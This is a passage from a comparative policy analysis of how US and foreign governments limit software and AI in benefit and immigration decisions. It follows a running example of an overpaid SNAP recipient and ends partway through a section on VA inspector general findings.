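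According to APHSA, the first version of the memo, issued in January 2024, required a waiver or a demonstration project for every use of AI. Under the 2025 version, AI that stays within the existing rules needs only ordinary approval.

Under USDA's tiers, a state needs permission to use a model that flags suspicious pay stubs for a worker to check, but it only has to give notice to use a bot like the one in Illinois, which processes no-change reports without a worker looking at the case. USDA has a good reason to be careful with flags, because a biased model can single out one group for extra checks, as the Dutch model did with foreign parents. But the tiers are backwards for a household with an unnoticed overpayment. A flag might have led someone to the mother's pay stub, while a no-change bot would keep paying her the wrong amount.

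States are now buying many such flagging tools because Congress will require most states with high payment error rates to pay part of the cost of benefits. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the buyers. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as untested. Michigan told state senators in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to review more cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

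That summer, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked whether Michigan had obtained federal approval first. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU also wanted evidence that the tool works on complicated applications and on applications from people whose first language isn't English. Federal approval seems to offer recipients little reassurance if a civil liberties group has to ask whether it was given, though the ACLU's question doesn't show that Michigan failed to get it.

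USDA also collects data after a major change. According to USDA's *A Review of Major Changes in Program Design and Management Evaluation Systems* (2026), reports of changes involving bots and nonmerit staff have risen noticeably. USDA now expects about 20 states a year to report a total of 40 changes, 33 of them major. For each major change, the state reports every quarter until a year after the change is fully in place, with separate figures for households that include older or disabled people.

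The standard figures cover how the state processes applications. USDA expects eight states a year to also report on customer service, because their changes involve call centers. It can request other data, such as figures on payment accuracy, but expects to do so with only one state a year. A state could therefore automate thousands of no-change reports and meet the standard reporting requirements without counting the incorrect benefits its bot continued. SNAP's quality control sample would include some of these cases, but the state would still have to trace the errors to the bot.

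### Why a bot can send a death notice but not renew a case

USDA does not decide how much freedom to give software by whether a decision continues or ends benefits. The examples in its memo do not follow the pattern that rule would produce, with the most freedom for renewals and the least for closures.

Georgia's bot handles some of the renewals most likely to be approved, those in which the household has sent electronic documents for everything it reported. Even so, the bot only prepares the case, and a merit worker must recertify the household. The worker may have to decide whether a pay stub is recent enough to represent the household's income, or work out why an address on the form differs from the one in the system. USDA also lets Georgia's virtual phone agents accept a report that someone has moved into or out of the household, but the agents can only flag it for a worker, who makes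 any update that calls for judgment.

The Texas bot's action is far more serious for the person, since it starts the process of ending all their benefits. But it acts only when a one-person household perfectly matches death records from the state's vital statistics office and the Social Security Administration. If the match is right, no judgment is needed, because a dead person who lived alone can't receive SNAP. The bot is probably limited to people living alone because when a member of a larger household dies, the survivors may still qualify for a different amount, which someone has to work out.

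The Illinois and New Mexico bots also exercise no discretion. If a household reports no change, its benefit stays the same.

The data behind these bots are not equally reliable, however. The Texas bot relies on official records. The no-change bots rely on the household's own statement, which may be perfectly true and still leave a mistake in place. If the mother truthfully reports no change after six months and the state doesn't find the error for another six, her debt grows by

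6 × $120 = $720

A worker who processed the report might not have noticed the error either, because nothing on it would have prompted her to open the old pay stub. To catch the error, the state would have had to compare the mother's income with wage records before accepting her report. A computer could do that comparison and send only the mismatches to a worker.

If the Texas bot is wrong, the notice gives the person a strong reason to call the agency, whereas a no-change mistake can go unnoticed for months. Even with a notice, an elderly woman who can't read her mail may lose her food benefits.

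No newer guidance seems to have replaced the 2025 automation memo, but USDA may loosen the staffing rule. In March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the federal standards for merit hiring, advised that states may choose their own staffing methods unless another law requires otherwise. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May 14 memo to the states, USDA said it was still reviewing how this advice fits with the SNAP statute. In the meantime, it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which nonmerit staff certify households.

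North Carolina has already used some of the new freedom. NCDHHS's *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025) lets counties use a contract agency to bring in people who earned merit status in another county, including retirees. Those people know the program, but a wider change could put less experienced contractors in charge of sign-off. If their employer were paid by the case, they would have a reason to accept whatever the software proposed, and the state could still truthfully say that a human had certified every household.

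### Renewing Medicaid from data

Medicaid goes further than SNAP in letting data support a favorable decision. Before asking for paperwork, a Medicaid agency must try an ex parte renewal, which uses the person's file and sources such as wage records. In many states, the eligibility system can do this without a worker.

If the data are missing or suggest that the person no longer qualifies, the agency must ask for the information it needs before it can end the coverage. Most people get a form with the known details filled in and have at least 30 days to return it. The check may have failed only because a database is out of date. If a woman lost her job in May, for example, the agency may still be looking at her wage records from March, and the form gives her a chance to update them.

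This arrangement suits Medicaid because the main question is usually whether income is below a limit. Suppose a state covers children in a family of three up to an income of about $50,000 a year, and the records show their mother earns $36,000. If the records omit $400 a month, her real income is $40,800, and the children still qualify. The same $400 would change her SNAP benefit by $120 a month, because SNAP adjusts the amount to income. Data accurate enough to renew Medicaid can therefore be too rough to set a SNAP benefit.

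Medicaid recipients also have a better chance of spotting a mistake. After an ex parte renewal, the agency must tell the recipient what it based the decision on and ask them to correct any errors. They don't have to reply if everything is right. If SNAP's approval notices worked like this, the mother would have seen the income the state had counted.

Some errors will remain, and a person kept on Medicaid by mistake may have to change insurance later. But requiring a form from everyone would almost certainly do more harm, because many eligible people lose benefits over missing paperwork. From 2027, the new work requirements will also require agencies to check facts that wage records don't show, such as whether someone volunteered for enough hours, so more people may get forms.

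### The 2023 fault in Medicaid renewals

In 2023, a programming error kept software from making favorable Medicaid decisions it should have made. States had kept nearly everyone on Medicaid during the pandemic, and that spring they resumed checking eligibility. Federal rules required them to check each person separately, but in many states the software checked the household as a whole.

The distinction matters because children usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents. If the mother who earns $36,000 lives in a state where the limit for parents is about $34,000, the data confirm that her two children qualify but not that she does. The system should renew the children at once and send a form about the mother. The faulty systems instead sent a form for the whole family and cut off all three if nobody returned it, even though the state didn't need the form to renew the children.

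The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicaid, warned all states about the problem in August 2023. In September it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the problem, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. CMS told those states to stop ending affected people's coverage for procedural reasons until they had fixed the problem.

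The safeguard against automatic termination didn't protect these children, because no system ended their coverage directly over a failed data check. Each family got a form, as the rules require, and lost coverage for not returning it. A worker reviewing the closures could have noticed that the data had already confirmed the children's eligibility, but only if the system displayed that result. Before the renewals began, a test using a made-up family with one eligible child and one ineligible parent would have exposed the fault in every state that had it.

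### Disability claims from veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to veterans whose injuries or illnesses are connected to their service. Its software can search a veteran's medical records for relevant evidence, such as blood pressure readings, and show it to the employee handling the claim. The VA has stated that AI does not issue denials and that an employee decides every disability claim.

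The two statements offer different protection. If the VA promised only that AI would not issue denials, software could still grant a claim alone, and nobody would check whether it had rated the disability too high. The promise that an employee decides every claim also covers grants. As written, that promise is close to what a footnote in USDA (2024) recommended for harmful approvals. The VA's inspector general has found errors in some decisions that employees made with the software's help, so having an employee decide doesn't guarantee a correct result.

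Keeping people in charge of these claims makes sense because, even when a record contains three blood pressure readings, someone may have to judge whether a condition began in service or how badly it limits the veteran. Two careful employees could disagree on these questions, but not on a perfect match with a death record.

Yet a wrong grant is less dangerous to a veteran than a wrong SNAP approval is to the mother. When the VA's own mistake is the only cause of an excessive award, federal law requires it to reduce or stop future payments without billing the veteran for past ones. The veteran then has less to live on than expected but doesn't owe the overpayment. The VA promises a human decision on every approval even though its approvals carry less risk of debt, while SNAP allows automatic no-change reports that can add to a debt every month. The degree of judgment each decision requires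 explains this difference better than the possible harm does.

### Unemployment claims

The Labor Department has given states conflicting instructions on automation in unemployment insurance. In a January 2021 letter described by Ho and colleagues, it reserved several tasks for merit personnel, including advising claimants about their eligibility, analyzing the facts to make a determination, and making the determination itself. Read strictly, the letter would rule out much more than fully automatic decisions. For example, a chatbot could not tell a claimant whether he qualifies, because only a public employee may give that advice.

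In a 2012 handbook, the Labor Department accepted that some states already decided certain questions automatically from a claimant's answers. These were limited issues other than past earnings, often whether the claimant was looking for work or available for it. The department said the facts "must lead to only one conclusion"; otherwise, an adjudicator had to step in.

The handbook would let software settle a case when the result is clear, such as when a claimant reports that he was in the hospital all week and couldn't have worked, in a state that pays only people who are able to work. It would not let software settle the case of a claimant who turned down a shift because the bus wasn't running, since someone may have to decide whether he should have found another way to get there. The 2021 letter has no such exception for easy cases, and Ho and colleagues call the department's guidance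 contradictory.

The 2021 letter is much clearer about overpayments and fraud. It requires a merit employee, not an automated system, to determine both. Ho and colleagues think this rule was probably a response to failures such as Michigan's MiDAS system. Between 2013 and 2015, the state accused about 40,000 people of fraud, mostly without human review before the accusation took effect. A later analysis found that 93 percent of the system's fraud determinations were wrong. More than 8,000 people eventually shared a $20 million settlement.

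Together, these rules protect a claimant late in the process. Suppose a man misunderstands an online question and answers that he was available for work when he wasn't. In a state that decides this issue automatically, software can approve his payment because his answer allows only one result. When the mistake is found months later, an employee has to determine the overpayment. The employee can prevent a false accusation, which matters a great deal, but the man has already spent the money, so a clearer question on the form would help him more than either rule.

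Ho and colleagues argue that lines like these have become untenable and that agencies should instead measure how well people and software perform together. They have a point, because the staffing rules determine who may decide, and a state can satisfy them with overworked employees who make many mistakes. But measurement can't fully replace the rules. If a test shows that software wrongly accuses 2 percent of claimants of fraud, each of those people still needs someone who can review the case and withdraw the accusation.

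### What federal agencies must do

OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers federal agencies' own use of AI, including at the VA and the Social Security Administration. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, including on someone's access to critical government services. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to decide requests for federal benefits, check whether people still qualify, detect fraud or impose penalties.

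An agency can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, because OMB applies the high-impact label whether or not a person oversees the decision. But the label applies only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. If a VA tool only gathers blood pressure readings, the VA could conclude that the employee's judgment is the main basis and that the label doesn't apply. An official who decides that AI in one of the presumed categories is not high-impact must document this, and the agency must publish a summary.

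Before using high-impact AI, the agency must test it and assess its likely effects. A reviewer who had no part in developing the AI checks the assessment, and someone signs to accept the risk. The signer is answerable for the tool, but not for each case it handles. The agency must then monitor the AI, train the employees who use it, and ask users and the public for feedback. It must also provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use and, where practicable, a way to prevent serious harm if the AI fails.

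Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met these requirements, and they must stop using any that doesn't. There are exceptions for small pilots and for cases in which an agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver, which the officer must review every year.

Favorable decisions count as high-impact too, because granting a request is also a decision. If the Social Security Administration used a machine learning model as the main basis for approving disability claims, it would have to test and monitor the approvals as well as the denials. A person would not necessarily have to review each one. OMB requires "suitable" oversight, which could mean sign-off on every case, review of a sample, or another approach the agency can justify.

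The duty to offer human review and an appeal is narrower. OMB limits it to "negative impacts," so someone approved for too much may have to wait for a review until the agency demands the money back. Most agencies will probably start offering review at that point, because OMB lets them meet the duty by adapting their existing appeals process for adverse actions.

OMB also excludes bots and other systems that follow only human-written rules. M-25-21 would therefore not apply to a federal agency's use of a bot like the one in Illinois, even if the bot continued many wrong payments.

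### What changed from M-24-10

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration's OMB had issued in March 2024. The older memo divided risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, and M-25-21 combines them into one category, high-impact AI. Both memos cover AI that is a principal basis for decisions about benefits, but not bots that follow fixed rules. Both require testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal.

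The main protections that M-25-21 drops from M-24-10 are the general duties to notify people and to offer them a human alternative. M-24-10 required agencies to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to let them choose a human instead of the AI where practicable. It also required agencies to check for discrimination and consult affected communities. M-25-21 keeps a shorter requirement to plan for risks such as unlawful discrimination, and it makes public consultation more flexible.

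Restoring the old notice would help a rejected applicant but do little for someone approved for too large a benefit. The notice applied to adverse decisions, so that person would have learned about the AI only when the agency cut the benefit or asked for money back. The right to choose a human could have helped earlier, but an applicant who expects a quick approval has little reason to ask for a slower process.

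### The US examples compared

The table arranges the examples by the features that seem to matter most. "Data certainty" means how safely an agency can rely on the information without asking anyone more questions.

| Example | Direction | Discretion | Data certainty | Harm from an error | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia's SNAP renewals | Often favorable | Some, especially over mismatches | Fairly high, with documents for everything reported | A debt, or too little money for food | A merit worker |
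| No-change reports in Illinois and New Mexico | Continues the current benefit | None | Mixed, because the report can be true and the file wrong | A debt that grows unnoticed, or a benefit that stays too low | A bot |
| Texas's death notices | Adverse | None | High, after a perfect match | A living person may lose food benefits | A bot, with notice |
| AI flags in SNAP | Undecided | Depends on the tool, but the worker must judge the case | Uncertain | Extra demands and possible delay | Usually a worker, after the flag |
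| Medicaid ex parte renewals | Favorable | Little | High when income is well below the limit | Disrupted insurance later on | Often software |
| Failed data checks in Medicaid | Undecided | Depends on the reply | Low | Loss of coverage if the form goes unanswered | The agency, after asking for information |
| VA disability claims | Either | Considerable | Varies with the medical evidence | Lost income after a wrong denial, but usually no debt after a wrong grant | An employee |
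| Simple unemployment issues | Either | None, if the facts allow one conclusion | Depends on the claimant's answers | Lost income, or a debt | Software in some states |
| Unemployment overpayments and fraud | Adverse | Considerable | Often disputed | A false debt or accusation | A merit employee |

Leaving out human review is hardest to justify for no-change reports. A bot can apply the rule perfectly, but the result is right only if the existing benefit was right. If it wasn't, the household may have to pay for the error. States could keep the bot and reduce this risk by checking income against wage records before each report takes effect, so that a worker reviews only the households whose income looks wrong.

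## Where do other governments draw the line?

US agencies mostly let software act alone where a decision needs no judgment, and some other governments use the same test. Others consider whether the decision favors the person, how much it affects them, or how the system scores on a risk questionnaire. These tests can lead to opposite results for the mother with the misread pay stub if no worker handles her case and software approves her for $420 a month instead of $300. The agency may later claim the difference back.

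### Does the decision favor the person?

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada lets software approve all or part of an application, but only an officer may refuse one. The department's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, adds that the software may not even recommend a refusal.

IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how Canada handles applications for visitor records, which let visitors stay longer. Software sorts the applications by complexity and sends the complex ones to an officer for a full review. For routine applications, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then runs the security and criminal checks, can overturn the eligibility finding, and makes the final decision.

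Officers wrote some of the sorting rules. Machine learning produced others by finding which kinds of past applications officers had approved. IRCC staff review these rules before using them, and the software can't change them on its own.

The system makes eligibility checks on simple visitor visa applications 87 percent faster, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). IRCC also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Without that training, officers could take a referral as an implicit recommendation to refuse.

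Some approvals involve no officer. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two such programs: the electronic travel authorization, which many visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada, and emergency travel permits for Ukrainians. In both, software can approve eligibility, clear the person to enter and make the final decision, using only rules that officers wrote.

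As a check on the visa software, IRCC redirects a percentage of the applications it has selected for automatic approval to a full human review. Suppose the software selects 10,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly, and IRCC redirects 5 percent at random. Officers would then review 500 files, of which about 10 would be wrong:

500 × (200 ÷ 10,000) = 10

If the officers recognize all 10, they can correct those cases before a decision and estimate that about one selection in 50 is wrong. The other 190 applicants would get only the shorter review unless IRCC used what it had learned to find them.

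### What visa applicants can see

Applicants can see little of this process. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, compared IRCC's published risk assessment of its visitor visa software, and an expert review of the model, with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. In the two documents, the system looked easy to understand. Its model is a decision tree, a chain of if-then questions, and IRCC kept that design when the expert reviewers suggested trying more complex designs. But IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, and applicants on Reddit were trying to work out from one another's results how much money or property was enough.

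In one forum post, a user described a friend who needed a visa to change planes in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the officer refused him partly because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel."

The study is good evidence that some applicants can't tell why they were refused, but weak evidence of how many. Only about 5 percent of the posts, or roughly 160, were specifically about visitor visas, and people whose applications go smoothly have less reason to post. The study also doesn't show that software contributed to any particular refusal. Das and colleagues note that officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should make officers less likely to defer to the software.

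Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari described a similar problem to the news site New Canadian Media. She said applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their file, and the records they can request don't plainly show whether it played a part. IRCC replied, in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. Those options don't help people the software approved by mistake, because they were never refused.

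IRCC's rule comes from immigration, where a mistaken approval might cost someone a plane ticket but doesn't normally create a debt. Canada's main pandemic benefit is a closer comparison. Its software could reject applications as well as approve them, so it didn't follow IRCC's rule. The rule would have protected people from automatic rejections, but not from the automatic approvals that later became debts. It would also let software approve the mother's $420.

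### Finland's exception for people who get what they asked for

Finland's general law on automation has a looser rule for some favorable decisions. Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), which amends the Administrative Procedure Act, lets software decide a case without human approval only if the individual can have the authority reconsider the decision free of charge. This condition doesn't apply when the software grants what the person requested and the request concerns nobody else.

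The exception affects what happens after the decision, since Finnish law also allows some automatic refusals. An older part of the same Act (Finlex, 2003) lets an authority omit its reasons when it grants such a request. A Finn in the mother's position might therefore get no explanation and have no guarantee of a free review, though the authority would have to tell her that software made the decision.

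Finnish Customs explains the exception by saying that customers who get what they asked for don't need the protection of having a person process the decision. In 2022, software made about 3.6 million of the agency's 3.76 million decisions. Finnish Customs uses software only to accept requests, apart from a few cases such as declarations that lapse because the customer does nothing. Since 2024, software has also been allowed to decide some requests for review, but only in the customer's favor. The tax authority has a similar power under Finlex's *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023).

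That reasoning suits customs declarations better than benefit claims, because a cleared declaration usually gives the person what they wanted and ends the matter. An approved benefit claim starts a series of payments that the agency may later ask the person to repay.

Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, automatically awards student aid when it grants exactly what the student applied for. Students can keep the aid only if their annual income stays under a limit, which was €18,720 in 2024 for someone who took nine months of aid. Kela's *Financial aid may be recovered from over 28,000 students* (February 2026) reported that up to 28,000 people might have to repay aid from 2024. The average debt was €1,087, and Kela adds a 7.5 percent surcharge to the aid it recovers.

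These debts came from students' earnings, not from faulty software, and a person may have reviewed some of the awards. As with the British carers, that reviewer could not have foreseen the extra earnings. Students can avoid the surcharge by returning the aid voluntarily, but the deadline for 2025 aid was April 30, 2026, and Kela won't check 2025 incomes until early 2027. A student who doesn't track her earnings may therefore learn of the debt two years after the first payment. An automatic warning when her earnings neared the limit would help her far more than a second review of her application.

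### How much does the decision affect the person?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, draft guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities listed both being entitled to a social benefit and being denied one as examples of legal effects. Mondaq gives housing and child benefit as examples of such benefits. The mother's approval would therefore fall under Article 22, just as a refusal would.

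An agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve." Under the draft guidelines, a human reviewer should consider all the available input and output data, which for the mother would include her pay stub. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, a benefit amount that software recommends and workers nearly always accept could count as an automated decision.

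The most important exception to Article 22 for benefits lets a country authorize automated decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards for people's rights. Finland's 2023 legislation provides this authorization, according to Traficom, the country's transport agency. The main safeguard is free review by a person, which the legislation doesn't guarantee to someone whose request the software grants in full.

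So Article 22 would cover the mother's approval because it has a legal effect, but she would lose the main safeguard because the decision was favorable. She would have good reason to ask a human to reconsider it if she knew that $120 of her benefit was a mistake she might have to repay, although Finland can reasonably argue that few people would ask this about a decision they like. The guidelines' interpretation of "legal effect" fits her case better than Finland's view of who needs protection.

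In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would end the general prohibition on solely automated decisions. Member states seem to have resisted, since a draft of their first compromise text omitted the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

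The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules. For most personal data, an organization may let software make significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Software that awards a disability benefit from medical evidence therefore faces stricter rules than software that calculates Universal Credit from wages.

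These British safeguards cover favorable decisions too, since a benefit award has a legal effect. But the claimant has to use them, and a mother whose payslip was misread in her favor is unlikely to do so.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing approvals that cause harm. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. This entry covers both a mistaken approval and the debt that arises when the authority reclaims the money.

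The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes interpreting its output, watching for automation bias, and overriding or stopping it. The agency that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Under Article 26(11), the agency must also tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them, whether those decisions are approvals or refusals.

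The Act does not require a person to sign off on every benefit decision. An agency might argue that it is enough for a trained official to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The right to an explanation is narrower than the duty to inform, because it covers only people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who receives $420 and believes the amount is correct wouldn't claim such harm.

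The Act could also fail to cover the tool that caused the error in the mother's case. It exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Software that reads a pay stub and enters the income in a database does this, so it would not count as high-risk, even though the system that approves her benefit might. The Act also does not cover systems that only apply rules written by people, so Kela's automatic student aid awards, which use no machine learning, would probably fall outside it.

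None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to begin in August 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). In May 2026, the European Parliament and the EU member states provisionally agreed on new fixed dates (Digital Policy Alert). The change took effect in July, and the duties for benefit systems now begin on December 2, 2027.

### Does the decision call for judgment?

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG). An authority may fully automate a decision if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose the outcome, such as whether to let someone pay a debt in installments. They have a margin of assessment when they must judge whether an imprecise condition applies and courts will largely accept their view, as with an examiner's grade.

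German benefit agencies have their own rule in section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X). Software may decide a case alone if there is no reason for an official to handle it. The agency must also consider any relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated process would miss. For example, if a claimant writes in a comment box that her employer has just cut her hours, the agency must consider this even if the software reads only the boxes with numbers.

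A benefit formula like SNAP's requires no judgment once the agency knows the income. A test based on discretion would therefore allow software to approve the mother for $420, even though the income figure is wrong. The software treats a misread figure as no less certain than a correct one.

The German benefits rule gives her slightly more protection, depending on what else is in her file. If she had also entered her pay on the form as $1,500 a month, while the software read $1,000 from her pay stub, the mismatch would be a good reason for an official to review the case. If the stub were the only evidence, nothing would prompt an official to review it.

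Finland uses this test alongside its exception for full approvals. Software may decide a case if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official could decide whether illness excuses a student's slow progress, and software could then calculate and issue the award. Kela applies the test strictly and automates a decision only when the facts are "completely indisputable."

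An indisputable decision can still take away someone's benefits. Kela's software cancels student aid when a student doesn't answer a request for information about academic progress, because it takes no judgment to see that a reply is missing. Canada's immigration department wouldn't let software refuse a visa because an applicant didn't reply. The Canadian rule would be better for a student who never saw the request, but it wouldn't protect the mother.

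### How high does the system score for impact?

Canada's federal government also has a broader test that applies to departments generally. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes this as a questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. The total score puts the system at one of four levels.

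The table lists the levels in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, with the rule on human involvement for each.

| Level | Expected impact | How lasting is it? | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | No, a human must make the final decision |
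| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | No, a human must make the final decision |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making draws the line between Levels II and III for both approvals and refusals. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The main changes were more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

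In the questionnaire as it stood before June 2025, a score of up to 50 percent put a system at Level I or II. A department could also earn a deduction of 15 percent from its raw score by taking enough steps to reduce risk, such as consulting experts and planning tests for bias. A system with a raw score of 55 percent would then end up at

55 × 0.85 = 46.75 percent

The system would drop from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The lower level makes sense if the precautions prevent mistakes, but consulting more experts doesn't help the mother if the software still misreads her pay stub.

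The questions suit harmful approvals better than the other tests do, because officials have to consider economic interests, how long an effect will last and whether it can be reversed. The mother's approval leads to a $1,080 debt that takes her three years to repay. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether that effect is short-term (Level II) or ongoing (Level III). They would probably choose Level II, since most of the approvals are correct and a debt of that size is unlikely to ruin a family.

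They might also overlook the debt. IRCC's visitor visa software is at Level II. Das and colleagues found that the department had rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact," partly because the software automates only positive decisions. A benefits agency that reasoned the same way would treat approvals as harmless and leave out a harm that the questionnaire is well suited to measure. The 2025 update may help because it added more detailed questions about impacts and more room to explain them.

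A score also applies to a whole system, not to each case. At Level II, software could approve the mother on its own even though her pay is irregular. At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision both for her and for a retired man whose pension the government already knows exactly. Some systems have no score. IRCC's electronic travel authorization, one of the two programs in which software can make the final decision, has no assessment because IRCC built it before assessments were required.

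The directive treats explanations differently from human involvement. For higher-impact systems, it requires an individual explanation when a decision denies a benefit or service, but not when it approves one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* prompts departments to consider everyone's economic interests, yet an approved person may never see the income figure behind the decision, even if it could cost her money.

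### Australia's reform after Robodebt

Australia has concentrated on giving people ways to challenge decisions, mainly because of Robodebt's false debts. In 2023, a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024.

Some changes are in place and others are still under discussion. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, examines whether they would prevent another disaster like Robodebt. He concludes that people once again have adequate ways to correct mistakes in their own cases. He finds the measures against errors that affect many people promising but untested, and he thinks the reforms do little about the deeper causes, such as the imbalance of power between the government and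 people on benefits.

Australia relies heavily on merits review, in which a tribunal can look at all aspects of a decision and make it again. This would have suited a Robodebt victim, who received a demand and knew it was wrong. It would do little for someone in the mother's position until the government claimed the money back. Legal scholars have proposed reforms that include human oversight of adverse decisions, but that oversight would not cover her approval either.

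Carney also discusses new regulatory bodies and more active oversight of automated decisions. Such a body could help the mother if it had the power to inspect approvals that nobody had complained about.

### The mother's approval under each test

The table shows what each test would mean for the mother if software alone approved her for $120 a month too much.

| Test | Does it cover her approval? | What happens before she is paid? | Main weakness |
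|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, as in Canada's immigration rule | No | Software can approve her, though an officer may check a sample | It treats a favorable decision as safe, whatever it costs her later |
| Effect, as in GDPR Article 22 | Yes | A person must decide, unless an exception applies | A country can authorize automation, and the remaining safeguards depend on her objecting |
| Discretion, as in Germany | Only if something in her file calls for an official | Software can approve her | It can't tell a misread income from a correct one |
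| Scored impact, as in Canada's directive | Yes | Software can approve her at Levels I and II, but a person must decide at Levels III and IV | Officials may leave the later debt out of the score |

Only the tests of effect and impact could stop this approval, and neither would do so reliably. Article 22 protects the mother better where no exception applies, because the agency must have a person decide even if she never asks. Once a country has authorized automation, she probably has no more protection than under the test of discretion. The impact score would protect her only if officials placed the system at Level III, and they would then have to review all its other cases too.

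Requiring a human decision only for refusals is the worst option for her, but it still has a purpose. If software wrongly refuses a family benefits, they may go hungry that month, and IRCC's approach would guarantee that a person makes any refusal. An agency could keep that guarantee and add a separate rule for risky approvals.

All four tests leave out whether the agency can take the money back. In Germany, section 45 of SGB X, part of the social code, generally bars an agency from withdrawing an unlawful favorable decision if the recipient trusted it and deserves protection, which is usually the case once she has spent the money. This doesn't protect someone who gave false information or should obviously have known that the decision was wrong. A German mother who sent in the right payslip would have a good chance of keeping what she had already spent, even though software may approve her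 claim without a human check.

Finnish recipients have less certainty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority generally needs a person's consent to correct a mistaken decision to their disadvantage, unless the error is obvious and the person caused it. But Kela's *Recovery of overpayments* states that the agency recovers all overpaid benefits. According to Kela's *If a benefit has been overpaid*, the agency asks for the person's side and for details of their finances before deciding, and it may reduce the amount. Kela's *Waiver of recovery and reduction of amount to be recovered* lists, as one factor, whether Kela or another authority caused the overpayment. SNAP has no such factor, so the American mother owes the full $1,080 unless she can show that she can't pay it within three years.

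The same automatic approval, even with identical software, formula and misread figure, is therefore riskier for a recipient in the United States than in Germany. The risk also varies between programs within one country. Veterans don't have to repay the VA's own mistakes, so a test that took repayment into account would call for more careful checks in SNAP than at the VA.

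## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Checking approvals more carefully helps people only if reviewers notice the mistakes. In the two US programs with the best records, reviewers missed a great many, often because their instructions were wrong. Experiments show that good advice from software makes caseworkers more accurate than they are without advice, while bad advice makes them less accurate. None of these studies directly compares how well people review approvals and denials.

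### Blood pressure claims at the VA

In December 2021, the VA began using software on claims from veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. The software listed blood pressure readings and prescriptions on a summary sheet for the rater, the employee who decides the claim. The sheet included a note that the software hadn't searched every source, so the rater had to check the rest by hand.

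The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general examined 60 of the first 183 claims for *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). For 28 of the 60, the evidence on the claim's sheet was wrong, duplicated or incomplete. In one case, the software recorded oxygen levels as blood pressure and dated a reading to 1902.

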